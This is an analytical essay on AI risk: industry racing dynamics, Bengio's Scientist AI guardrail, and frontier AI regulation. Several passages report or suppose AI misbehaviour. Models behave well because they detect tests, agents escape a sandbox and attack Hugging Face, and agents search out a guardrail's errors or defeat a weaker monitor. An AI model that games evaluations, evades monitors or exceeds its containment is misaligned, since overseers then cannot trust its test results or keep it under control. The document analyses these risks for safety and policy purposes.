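Bengio's warning also depends on how fast people are learning to control AI, but nobody has a measure of safety progress comparable to Epoch AI's index or to pretraining loss.

Good behaviour is easier to fake than ability. A model can't solve a hard mathematics problem without the ability to do so, but it may behave well in a test only because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers writing in METR's *Notes* in November had AI agents examine 19 tests of alignment and 36 of ability. They found that recent models were increasingly able to tell which kind of test they were taking, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap.

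Developers could instead plant violations and count how many their monitors catch, but the results could still mislead. Hypothetically, if a monitor's catch rate rose from 90% to 95% in a year while attempted violations rose tenfold, it would miss five times as many violations as before.

Bengio's claim that AI is advancing much faster than people are learning to manage its risks is a judgement, not a measurement. The July incident supports his view, since OpenAI took a week after the attack to realise that its agents were responsible. But one company's slow response can't show whether safety in general is catching up with AI or falling further behind.

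### Why the companies say they can't stop alone

Amodei accepts that commercial competition can produce a "race to the bottom", but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely.

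He also argues that a careful company does more good by staying in the race, especially at the front. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which he says then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". He acknowledges a drawback, which is that a company that stays ahead also speeds up the whole field.

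Competition law also makes it hard for companies to slow down together, because it generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

Bengio told the Security Council that the AI race is "not a law of nature" and is "a race where everyone loses". Asked whether the companies can slow down, he said "They can", but immediately added that "we shouldn't count on it". He therefore blamed the companies for their choices but did not predict that they would make better ones. If everyone loses, though, it isn't obvious why the companies keep racing.

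### A two-company game

A simple game with invented numbers can explain this. Two companies each choose to slow down or race. If both slow down, each gains 3. If only one races, it gains 4 by getting ahead, and the other gains 1. If both race, each gains 2, because neither gets ahead and both take less care.

Now let each company that races add a probability q of a disaster that costs both companies 10. The expected results for one company are:

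| Risk added by each racer (q) | Both slow down | It races, rival slows | It slows, rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 5% | 3 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 15% | 3 | 2.5 | −0.5 | −1 |

At 5%, racing is better whatever the rival does. It gives a company 3.5 instead of 3 if the rival slows down, and 1 instead of 0.5 if the rival races. Both companies therefore race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had slowed down. This is the trap the companies describe. There is no trap at 15%, because slowing down is then better whatever the rival does. The better choice changes at 10%, where the 1 that a company always gains by racing equals the expected loss that racing adds, 10 × q.

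A company's choice depends on how large it believes the risk is. If one company believes q is 5% and the other believes it is 15%, the first races even if the second slows down, so the more optimistic company exposes both to the danger. The trap also returns if each company thinks it is the careful one. Each might accept that racing by its rival adds 15% but believe that its own racing adds only 3%, in which case both race. Amodei's case for building AI carefully at the frontier is vulnerable to this problem, even if he is right about Anthropic.

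The other condition is that the company bears the loss. If its owners expect to suffer only a quarter of the damage, because courts, governments or the public would absorb the rest, the threshold rises from 10% to 40%. The public is not a player in this game. Suppose a disaster would also cause a loss of 1,000 for everyone else. At a risk of 1%, a company that races gains 0.9 for itself and imposes an expected loss of 10 on other people. The public therefore has a strong reason to want a say, even if both companies are content to take the risk.

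The game has only one round, which makes slowing down look harder than it is. Real companies watch each other for years. Each could slow down as long as the other does, and go back to racing if the other cheats. With no risk of disaster, a company that cheats gains 1 in that round but loses 1 in every later round, so slowing down is worthwhile if it values the next round at least half as much as the current one. A risk of disaster makes cheating even less attractive.

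But this works only if the companies can detect cheating, and if there are later rounds. Outside evaluators and published loss figures could help with detection. Recursive self-improvement could remove the later rounds, because a company that got far enough ahead might never face retaliation. The belief that AI will soon improve itself therefore makes slowing down seem more urgent but also harder to agree on.

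### What the companies have done

The heads of the leading companies now talk as if they believe the risk is high. "We need to slow down," Amodei said in a mid-September interview, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. In an essay the same week, he warned that within six to 12 months a group of agents like the one in July could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

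He did not favour a pause in 2023, when Bengio signed the letter calling for one. He writes that models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, and that slowing down to study them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He is asking for slower progress and more checking, but says explicitly that training need not halt.

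OpenAI made a similar admission on 16 September. It said it did not believe the industry had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits Six More Instances of AI Models Acting Deceptively*, 2026). The phrase "for much longer" left room to continue at maximum speed for a while.

OpenAI has paused some of its work twice. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order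 to halt.

OpenAI's second pause was under way when Bengio told the Security Council that the companies could slow down. The pause supports his claim in a narrow sense, because OpenAI stopped without waiting for its rivals. It also stayed near the front. By 17 November, Epoch AI was reporting that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2's record. But a company can make up for eleven lost days much more easily than for a lost year. Both pauses were also responses to problems inside OpenAI, which makes them more like stopping to fix a fault than an industry choosing to slow down.

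Anthropic let outside evaluators work inside the company, and in December it published its loss curve. It also released the record-breaking Fable 5.2 eight weeks after Amodei said "We need to slow down". The release was consistent with his position, because he wants companies to slow down together and is not proposing to stop releasing models. But there is no public record of a leading company accepting slower progress for months because of the general danger. Under the numbers used in the game, companies would behave this way if they put the risk below the threshold or expected others to bear most of the loss.

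### Investors and China

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but that it "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". His evidence is that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press. Fortune reported that a securities filing earlier that month had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, and at that rate the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue.

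A company in that position needs its income to grow very quickly, and better models are the most obvious way to achieve that. In the game, investors who reward the leader raise the prize for getting ahead. If the only company still racing gained 5 instead of 4, it would keep racing until the risk reached 20%. Anthropic's legal form may help a little. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can weigh other people's interests against those of its shareholders. That allows them to slow down, but the company would still have to pay for its data centres.

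Rivalry with China is the companies' strongest argument against slowing down. Epoch AI gave the Chinese model Kimi K3 a score of 157 in July 2026, a level that an American model had passed in March. The best American score in July was about five points higher. If American companies halved their progress to 7 points a year while Chinese companies continued at 14, the lead would disappear in about nine months. This estimate is rough because the margins of error are nearly as large as the gap and the figures exclude unreleased models.

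With a lead that small, a long American slowdown would probably let China catch up. But the small lead also weakens one of the main reasons to race, because an American company can't gain much time for safety by winning. Bengio told the Council that the race "threatens every nation", China included, and Beijing has its own reasons to fear an AI system that nobody can control. Whether the two governments can act on that depends on treaties and verification. In September, the American president dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes", according to RTL Today.

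### Could they agree on a speed limit?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun work on a joint standards body by mid-September. A common standard would address the trap, because each company could slow down knowing that two of its main rivals were doing the same. But it would not bind Chinese developers, and agreeing on the details has been difficult. In October, Altman took OpenAI's staff through three proposals the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that the company would soon discover how hard it is to pace AI, let alone get all the leading developers to agree on a method.

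Pachocki's loss figures were meant to support his proposal that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross the next limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Altman called such limits "very wise", and Cotra welcomed loss as a natural measure to base them on. Mowshowitz warns that loss figures from different companies are hard to compare, because their models divide text into different fragments and learn from different data.

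A limit on loss might also give companies bad incentives. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the proposal on behalf of Anthropic but sees three drawbacks. Lorica explains that companies that could not improve pretraining would have reason to get more out of reinforcement learning instead. Bengio blames reinforcement learning for much of the agents' misbehaviour, so the limit could slow the safer stage of training while speeding up the more dangerous one. Companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods and leap ahead once the limit rose.

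Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much such a limit could slow progress. Among reasoning models with downloadable weights, scores on Epoch AI's index rose 52% as fast at constant loss as they did at the frontier of that group (plausible range 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, the limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially once companies had to put all their effort into the other stages.

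Even a well-designed limit would need somebody to enforce it. Amodei compares the evaluators inside Anthropic to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because governments require them and can impose heavy fines. He also expects evaluators to end up either outmatched or looking for jobs at the company they inspect, where the pay is far higher. A company can easily keep to a voluntary limit while it is well below it, but that will be harder for the first company to reach the limit with a better model ready to train and investors waiting for it.

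## Could Bengio's "Scientist AI" be a safer design?

Slowing down would give developers time, but they would still need something safer to build. Bengio proposes Scientist AI, a system with no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) described the idea without equations. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio and 15 co-authors, July 2026) supplied the mathematics. The case for the design is still almost entirely theoretical.

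### Predicting without a stake in the result

Bengio thinks training AI by imitation or by reward gives it goals nobody chose, so he would train a system to explain its data instead. In *Introducing LawZero*, he compares this system to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues break agency down into intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances", the ways a system can act on the world. They want to increase intelligence while limiting the other two. In an April 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Bengio gave the example of a climate model, whose forecast is the same whether or not it leads people to do something stupid.

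Researchers had thought about "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions, long before LawZero existed. Bengio sees a serious flaw in training an oracle by rewarding it for predictions that come true. That reward would favour lying now if the lie made later predictions easier, for instance by persuading people to provide more computing power. It could also favour getting rid of people, because the world would be easier to predict without them.

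Scientist AI would therefore learn only from a fixed collection of past data, and training would never reward or penalise an answer for its effects. Developers could add later records of those effects to the data for a new training run, but could not use them to choose between versions of the current system. LawZero calls this "consequence invariance". The system could still predict what would happen if it gave a certain answer.

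### Explaining what people say

Scientist AI would learn from much the same text as today's models, but software would label the text first. Most of it would become "communication acts", which record that a particular source made a claim at a particular time. The software would label a much smaller set of statements as factual, including computer-checked proofs, program outputs, and scientific measurements.

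Suppose the data include many posts claiming that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model learns to predict when people write such things. Scientist AI has to explain why they wrote them, and it weighs the possible explanations by Bayes' rule:

P(explanation | data) ∝ P(explanation) × P(data | explanation)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right is the explanation's probability before the system sees any data, and the second is how probable the explanation makes the data. A flat Earth would explain the posts but make satellite photographs very improbable, while a shared false belief explains the posts and fits the photographs.

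Simpler explanations start out more probable. If each extra bit (binary digit) needed to state an explanation halves its starting probability, an explanation 10 bits longer than its rival starts out 1,024 times less probable. It becomes more probable than its rival only if it makes the data more than 1,024 times as probable as the rival does.

No computer could compare every possible explanation, so Scientist AI would use two parts to approximate this comparison. The Explainer model proposes a few possible facts relevant to a question, such as a speaker's motives or the steps of a proof. The Predictor, a neural network, estimates how likely those facts are and how likely the answer is in each case. The system then averages the answers.

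Whenever someone in the data makes a claim, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim among the possible facts. This should teach the Predictor to estimate what is true in politics or psychology, where hardly any statements carry the factual label. A user could then ask whether a claim is true, not just what a person would say about it. Wiblin pointed out that current models already reject most conspiracy theories. Bengio agreed but said they still pick up biases that most people share.

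### Blocking a dangerous action

LawZero wants to use the Predictor first as a guardrail for existing AI agents. Before an agent acts, the Predictor estimates the probability that the action will cause a specified harm, and software blocks the action if that probability is above a limit. Bengio thinks society should set the limit, because setting it means deciding how much risk to accept.

*AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the Predictor gives a 90% probability to the explanation that the patch is genuine, in which case installing it has a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm. It gives 10% to the explanation that an intruder has tampered with the patch, in which case the chance of harm is 30%. The total risk is

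0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 30% = 0.09% + 3% ≈ 3.1%

With a limit of 1%, the guardrail blocks the patch, even though the risk is only 0.1% under the most likely explanation. A system that relied only on that explanation would have installed the patch.

A fixed limit doesn't account for the danger of doing nothing. If leaving the software unpatched had a 5% chance of causing the same harm, blocking the patch would make that harm more likely. Bengio and his co-authors use a rule that withholds an output if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, log(p / (1 − p)), by a set amount or more compared with withholding it. If the chance of harm without the patch were 0.1%, installing it would multiply the odds of harm by about 32. But they assume that doing nothing is the cautious choice, and they leave cases where it isn't to separate analysis.

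The Predictor could also give a range instead of a single figure. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes that a guardrail should use the top of the range and be able to defer a decision as well as allow or block an action. If the range for the patch were 0.5% to 4%, the guardrail would compare 4% with the limit, not 0.5%.

Small risks also add up. If an agent took 100 actions, each with an independent 1% chance of causing harm, there would be a 63% chance that at least one would. Bengio and his co-authors therefore set a second limit on the total risk from everything the system does, but they acknowledge that checking each output does not guarantee that the total will stay below it. In the Hugging Face incident, hundreds of agents divided up the work, so a guardrail that checked one command at a time could have missed what they were doing together.

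### Building agents from the same predictor

Even with a guardrail, the agent itself remains untrusted. In the longer term, Bengio hopes to build the agent from the Predictor, which can estimate the probability that an action will achieve a user's goal while meeting a safety condition. A program could ask the Predictor about many possible actions and choose the one with the highest probability. The goal would be stated in the question, where people could inspect it.

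An agent searching for the best action can end up searching for the guardrail's mistakes. Suppose a guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in 1,000. An agent that considered 10,000 harmful actions would find about ten that passed. An agent trained by reinforcement learning could also learn which kinds of harmful action tend to pass, much as people find prompts that get round a chatbot's safeguards.

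Bengio accepts that no guardrail can stop an agent trained to defeat it. "The scenario of a completely adversarial case is hopeless," he told 80,000 Hours. He wants a single neural network to choose actions and judge their risks, so that developers control both the agent and the guardrail. They would train it not to favour actions when its estimates of harm were uncertain. This should prevent an agent from getting past a weaker guardrail, but a network that does both jobs will have the same blind spots in both.

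In April Bengio said he could extend the Predictor's safety mathematics to such agents, but the published theorem does not cover them. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes them as current research.

### What LawZero has built and tested

LawZero started in June 2025 with about $30 million. By April 2026 it had raised about $35 million from philanthropy, according to Bengio. On 16 September, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million. *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026) reported that the money would go towards an office in Berlin and a partnership for computing power in Canada.

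Bengio and his co-authors set out what the labelling software must do but provide no finished algorithm for it, and LawZero's research page lists no test of a trained Scientist AI. The page does describe one set of experiments on existing open models with 8 to 32 billion weights. The researchers blanked out some of a model's internal signals, or added random noise to them, while the model processed one sentence. The models could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Some training methods disturb a network in similar ways, so a model might be able to detect when it is in training. This finding adds to Bengio's worries about current models but does not show that Scientist AI works.

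In April he said LawZero planned to train models with fewer than 10 billion weights from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It also planned to retrain larger existing models and measure whether they became less deceptive as the retraining went on.

LawZero had already found that retraining open models even slightly, on any data, lowered their scores on standard benchmarks. Bengio suspects the models had been overfitted to those benchmarks, so a lower score after retraining would not necessarily mean that his method had made a model less capable.

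*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026), a paper from outside LawZero, is the nearest thing to a test of the guardrail. It examined other guardrails that predict the consequences of an agent's actions. They could provide useful protection, but the benefit varied between models and settings. They could also stop agents from finishing tasks, and they needed substantially more computing power. Relying more on the predictions did not steadily improve safety. Scientist AI's predictions might be better, but LawZero will have to show that.

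### Could the Predictor develop goals anyway?

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an online critique, argues that the design would have the same kind of alignment failures as AI agents. For example, a network that learned to predict might also develop an internal process that pursued a goal, and training might not remove that process if the predictions were good.

Bengio's reply is a theorem about "dangerous" Predictors, which are those that would raise the risk of a specified harm above an acceptable level despite the guardrail. In simplified notation, the theorem is

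P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group of randomly initialised Predictors with similar training error. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a billion.

Bengio and his co-authors expect R to be tiny because the harms they consider would require many wrong safety judgements that fit together. They imagine a mental health chatbot whose guardrail would have to make 100 such errors for each of 100 users. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 happening would be 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They expect C to be small because nothing in the training rewards harm.

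However, one mistake in a neural network can affect many answers. If the Predictor misunderstood a whole type of manipulative reply, that could cause all 10,000 errors, and it might be far more likely than the calculation suggests. Bengio and his co-authors stress that the theorem itself does not assume independence, but they have no practical way to calculate R or C. Experiments could show that dangerous Predictors are common, but failing to find any would not prove that they are rare. The proof takes only a few lines once the assumptions are in place, so whether the theorem is reassuring depends almost entirely on those assumptions.

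The mathematical guarantee also requires training from scratch. Bengio thinks ordinary pretraining already gives models hidden goals, yet LawZero's quickest way to make a useful guardrail is to retrain an ordinary model. He told 80,000 Hours that this is "probably going to be fine anyway", but the experiments still need to test that.

A system could also contain knowledge that it does not report. Researchers call the problem of extracting this knowledge "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK). According to a summary of his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio holds that the system might withhold knowledge but would not lie. The Explainer must state its possible facts in ordinary language, and the Predictor checks how well they fit together. That would expose some hidden reasoning, but Bengio and his co-authors admit that a network may hold information that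 never appears in words.

### Who decides what counts as harm?

Some researchers want mathematical proof that an AI system is safe, which would require a formula for harm. Bengio thinks such a formula is essentially impossible where people and society are involved. He would instead describe harm in ordinary language and have the Predictor account for several interpretations.

Suppose an agent proposes to send a patient's records to another hospital. The probability of harm may be close to zero if "harm" means physical injury, but close to 100% if it includes any loss of privacy. A Predictor that gave the broader interpretation a 20% probability would estimate the risk at about 20%, and the guardrail would block the transfer.

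This is a sensible way to handle unclear instructions, but it could block a lot of useful work, because many ordinary actions are harmful under some interpretation. It also doesn't help when people understand each other but disagree about which harms matter, a choice Bengio and his co-authors leave to people.

They argue that the definition of harm does not have to be perfect because it affects only the guardrail, and the Predictor has no goal that would lead it to exploit a loophole. This argument is weaker for the agents Bengio wants to build later. Those agents would search for actions that achieve a goal and pass the safety check, so a loophole would matter much more.

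### Will the estimates hold up in new situations?

Neural networks often do badly on questions unlike those in their training data. Bengio expects Scientist AI to do better because it would learn the causes of events, which change less than the events' appearance. If it lacked a good basis for an answer, it should also give a probability far from 0% or 100% with a wide margin of error, and the guardrail could reject the action.

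This protects people only if the system can detect gaps in its own knowledge. If the Explainer in the patch example never proposes that an intruder has tampered with the patch, the estimated risk is 0.1% and the guardrail lets the patch through. An Explainer that drew explanations at random, in proportion to their probability, would miss the tampering 35% of the time with ten draws and about 0.5% of the time with 50. A trained Explainer should do better than random draws, but it may never propose a kind of attack unlike anything in its data.

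The theorem doesn't solve this problem. It measures safety against the best estimate the available data allow, and that estimate may miss a danger. The separate argument for accuracy still allows overconfident answers to some rare questions, though such answers should become rarer with more training. That may be good enough for ordinary use, but an agent trying to get past the guardrail could seek out those questions.

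### Would anyone choose it over today's agents?

Companies want AI that does work for them, but Bengio long presented Scientist AI mainly as a system that does not act. He now admits he could have explained it better. In response, he proposes to start with a guardrail for existing agents and then build safer agents from the same Predictor.

Wiblin wondered whether those agents would be any good in practice. Earlier language models knew a great deal but struggled to use a web page until developers trained them to take actions. Bengio answered that Scientist AI could learn from records of what other agents did and what happened next, without being rewarded for success. It could also help plan experiments by estimating how much each one would reduce its uncertainty, while the guardrail ruled out harmful ones.

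Bengio even thinks that Scientist AI could be more capable than current models, because it would have to reason in steps that fit together logically. Wiblin doubted this, since companies would presumably be investing in the approach if it were true. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that the companies were too busy competing to consider another method. The mathematics has been public since July, so only his second explanation still applies.

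Bengio expects the first customers to come from fields where a mistake can do serious damage. A bank might accept a slightly less capable system if it were much less likely to do something disastrous. But companies that preferred the more capable system would still pose a danger.

### Could it come too late?

Bengio agreed with Wiblin that a guardrail as capable as the agent it checks would roughly double the computing required. He suggested that the guardrail might need less computing than the agent, because it would specialise in predicting harm. But he warned in the same interview that an agent could defeat a less intelligent monitor, so a guardrail that uses less computing may not be good enough for the most capable agents.

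Scientist AI could reuse current network designs and most training techniques, which would keep the extra cost down. Bengio still estimated that training a full-scale model from scratch would take billions of dollars. He thinks hundreds of millions are enough for a proof of concept, which might persuade companies, governments or donors to pay for the rest. The money from Canada and Germany could therefore pay for a convincing demonstration, but probably not for a rival to the leading models.

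Time may be a bigger constraint than money. In April Bengio said a small guardrail could come quickly, but that safe agents might take "more years than months". If Amodei was right in September that agents could take over the internet within six to 12 months, the guardrail might arrive in time to help, but Bengio's safe agents almost certainly would not. To allow for this, Bengio plans to produce useful but imperfect versions along the way. He does not promise they will be ready soon enough, but argues that the stakes justify trying.

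Wiblin also raised the concern that the same researchers might do more good by improving current methods. If those methods could cut the risk of disaster from 50% to 10%, even a perfect new design could remove only the last 10 percentage points, a quarter as much. Bengio's answer was to do both, since his research costs a small fraction of what companies spend. That answers the concern about money, but people with the skills for this work are much scarcer. Still, even on Wiblin's hypothetical numbers, success with current methods would leave a 10% risk, and Bengio already calls 1% unacceptable.

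The design also can't stop people from misusing it. Somebody could remove the guardrail, or use an honest Predictor to plan something harmful. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that because he now sees a way to prevent accidental loss of control, he thinks a small group using AI to seize power is probably the more likely catastrophe.

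## What rules does he ask for, and how far do they exist?

A safe design would not stop other developers from building a dangerous one, so Bengio also wants governments to control what developers may build. At the Security Council in September, he proposed that no company or country should develop an AI system that could cause large-scale harm. He asked for proof of safety, licences, compulsory liability insurance, incident reports, scientists independent of the companies, and international agreements.

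He takes most of these demands from older industries. In a Berlin lecture on 6 November, covered in Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI*, he said "we are all guinea pigs in an enormous experiment" and compared AI with aviation, construction and medicines. Companies in those fields must show independent evaluators that their products are safe, while AI companies still do much of the evaluation themselves.

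Some governments have begun to regulate frontier AI, but their laws mostly require developers to assess and describe their own models. Of Bengio's demands, incident reporting is the closest to being met, while compulsory insurance and binding treaties are the furthest away.

### What the law requires now

| | European Union: AI Act | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
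| Training that brings a model under the rules for the most powerful models | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Main duties | Test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft | Publish a safety plan and follow it; publish a report on each new model | Similar to California's |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
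| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The European law has much more force. At Anthropic's rate of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, California's largest fine equals about eight minutes of revenue, while the EU's could reach about $2 billion. The European Commission can also test a model itself and order a developer to withdraw it from the European market. But the Act applies to models companies put on that market, so it may not cover a research model a company keeps to itself, like the one behind most of the July attack.

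Congress has passed nothing comparable. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that lawmakers had little consensus and that the president still opposed regulation. Companies pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

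A bipartisan House draft bill from June would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). It would also suspend state laws on AI development for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

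A later Senate draft comes closer to what Bengio wants. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), it would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also override state laws. In October Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released her own principles, which include a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

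State laws are the main binding rules on frontier AI in the United States, so a weak federal law that replaced them could leave AI companies with fewer duties than they have now. The bills were still in committee in December, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). The article also cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI, though "guardrails" could mean anything from a label on chatbots to a licence.

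Canada, Bengio's own country, earlier proposed an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, but the bill lapsed in January 2025 when the government ended the parliamentary session. Prime Minister Mark Carney has since talked repeatedly about working with the EU on AI safety, as RTL Today noted. His government is also helping to pay for LawZero, but that funding does not oblige any developer to use LawZero's research.

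### Proof of safety before training and before release

Bengio wants developers to convince outside experts that each system is "safe to train and safe to deploy". Similarly, a drug company needs permission before it gives a new drug to volunteers, and again before it sells it.

For AI, the demonstration would probably be a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough, with evidence for each step. Nuclear engineers have used safety cases for decades. An AI developer might argue that a model lacks the ability to break into other companies' computers. If the model has that ability, the developer must show that it could not get out of its test environment, or that it would not try. The experts then look for the weakest step in the argument.

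Such a review might have stopped the July test. OpenAI could not have argued that its models were bad at hacking, and agents had already taken over a shared service inside the sandbox. An outside expert who knew this would have had good reason to reject the test.

OpenAI described its own safety cases in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. These reviews alone would come too late to prevent an accident like the one in July, which involved a research model under test. OpenAI can also change its policy, whereas a law would bind both OpenAI and its rivals.

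The main objection is that nobody can prove an advanced AI system safe. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about

3 / n

After 3,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as one in a thousand. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million clean tests. Even then, the result would apply only to situations like those tested, and only if the model did not behave better because it detected the tests. Drug trials have the same statistical weakness, but a rare side effect harms one patient at a time, and the regulator can withdraw the drug.

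Engineers in aviation and nuclear power partly avoid this problem by testing safety barriers separately. If three independent barriers each fail once in 100 attempts, all three will fail together once in a million. But a capable agent might get past all three for the same reason, so the experts would also have to attack them together.

The check before training is harder still, because there is no finished model to test. Developers can extrapolate from smaller models, but they would have to base their case mostly on containment and monitoring. A regulator could start with a modest requirement, such as evidence that a developer would notice an escape within an hour, rather than the week OpenAI took.

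### Licences

Under a licensing system, the developer has to wait for a regulator's permission. The regulator could attach conditions, such as limits on who may use the model, and revoke the licence if the developer broke them. Bengio cites medicine, aviation and nuclear energy as precedents and says licensing would encourage safe development.

The EU's power to remove a model from its market is the closest equivalent in force, but developers do not need permission before releasing one. In 2026, the US government also influenced who could use Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, but it did so by asking the companies.

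Licensing could protect the largest companies from competition. If a review cost $50 million, Anthropic would spend less than 0.1% of a year's revenue on it, at its third-quarter rate, while a company with annual revenue of $100 million would spend half. Large companies can also afford more lobbyists to influence the licensing conditions.

One answer is to exempt small developers. California's strictest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and anyone who can afford to train a leading model can probably afford a review. But training methods keep improving, so a future model below today's computing threshold could be as dangerous as one above it now. If the regulator lowered the threshold to keep up, more small developers would need a licence.

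A developer that publishes a model's weights might never qualify for a licence, because it can't guarantee that users will keep the model's safeguards. But at the Security Council, Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, wanted more open-source AI to spread control, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He warned about the "asymmetry of powerful AI" between a few companies or countries and everyone else.

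This is awkward for Bengio because he also wants to prevent concentration of power. He would instead give the public a say over powerful systems without giving everyone a copy. That seems the better choice for models that could help somebody cause a pandemic, but it is much less persuasive for models that are merely useful and might compete with the leaders.

### The cost of waiting

Critics have long said that drug regulators are too cautious. Everyone can see the victims of a harmful drug, but nobody can say exactly which patients a delayed drug would have saved, so regulators have an incentive to delay. A licensing body for AI would have the same incentive. As an example of what might be at stake, Amodei told the Council that Anthropic had announced the discovery of a molecular machine that could lead to a new way of editing genes.

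How much a review slows progress depends on when it happens. Suppose a developer produces a new generation of models every six months and each review takes three. If the review comes before release, every model reaches the public three months late, but the developer can train the next one in the meantime, so progress continues at the same rate. If the review comes before training and the developer has to wait for it, each generation takes nine months and progress slows by a third.

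Because Bengio wants both reviews, the second example is the relevant one for critics who worry about lost benefits. Regulators could reduce those losses by reviewing plans while the previous model is still in training. They could also approve narrow uses early, as they sometimes do for drugs when patients have no alternative.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance would make developers pay for the risk of an accident before one happened. Suppose a developer has a 1% annual chance of causing an accident that costs other people $1 billion. An insurer would have to charge at least $10 million a year to cover the expected loss. If better containment halved the chance, the developer could save about $5 million a year, and the insurer would have a reason to send inspectors to check the containment.

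Compulsory cover would also weaken the incentive to race, because companies would have to pay for more of the possible damage in advance.

None of the three laws in the table requires liability insurance. The EU's new product liability directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, doesn't either. It treats software as a product and lets injured people claim compensation for defects without proving negligence. But only individuals can claim, so it would not help a company like Hugging Face.

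Insurers have very little data on accidents with frontier AI. They could not cover the largest losses, and no policy can compensate anyone for human extinction. The American nuclear industry also faces losses too large for insurers. Each plant must carry $500 million of insurance, and if an accident costs more, all the operators pay into a shared fund, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Amodei has warned that AI agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A loss of $200 billion would be about twelve times what the nuclear scheme can pay.

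Insurance is therefore a sensible remedy for break-ins, deleted databases and perhaps a bank shutdown. For the catastrophes that worry Bengio most, insurance could only supplement a power to stop the developer before the harm happens.

### Incident reports

Bengio wants "a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting mechanism". In aviation, investigators learn from near misses as well as crashes. Pilots in the United States can report their own mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA and gain some protection from penalties.

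The definition matters a great deal. California counts an event as a critical safety incident in any of four cases:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
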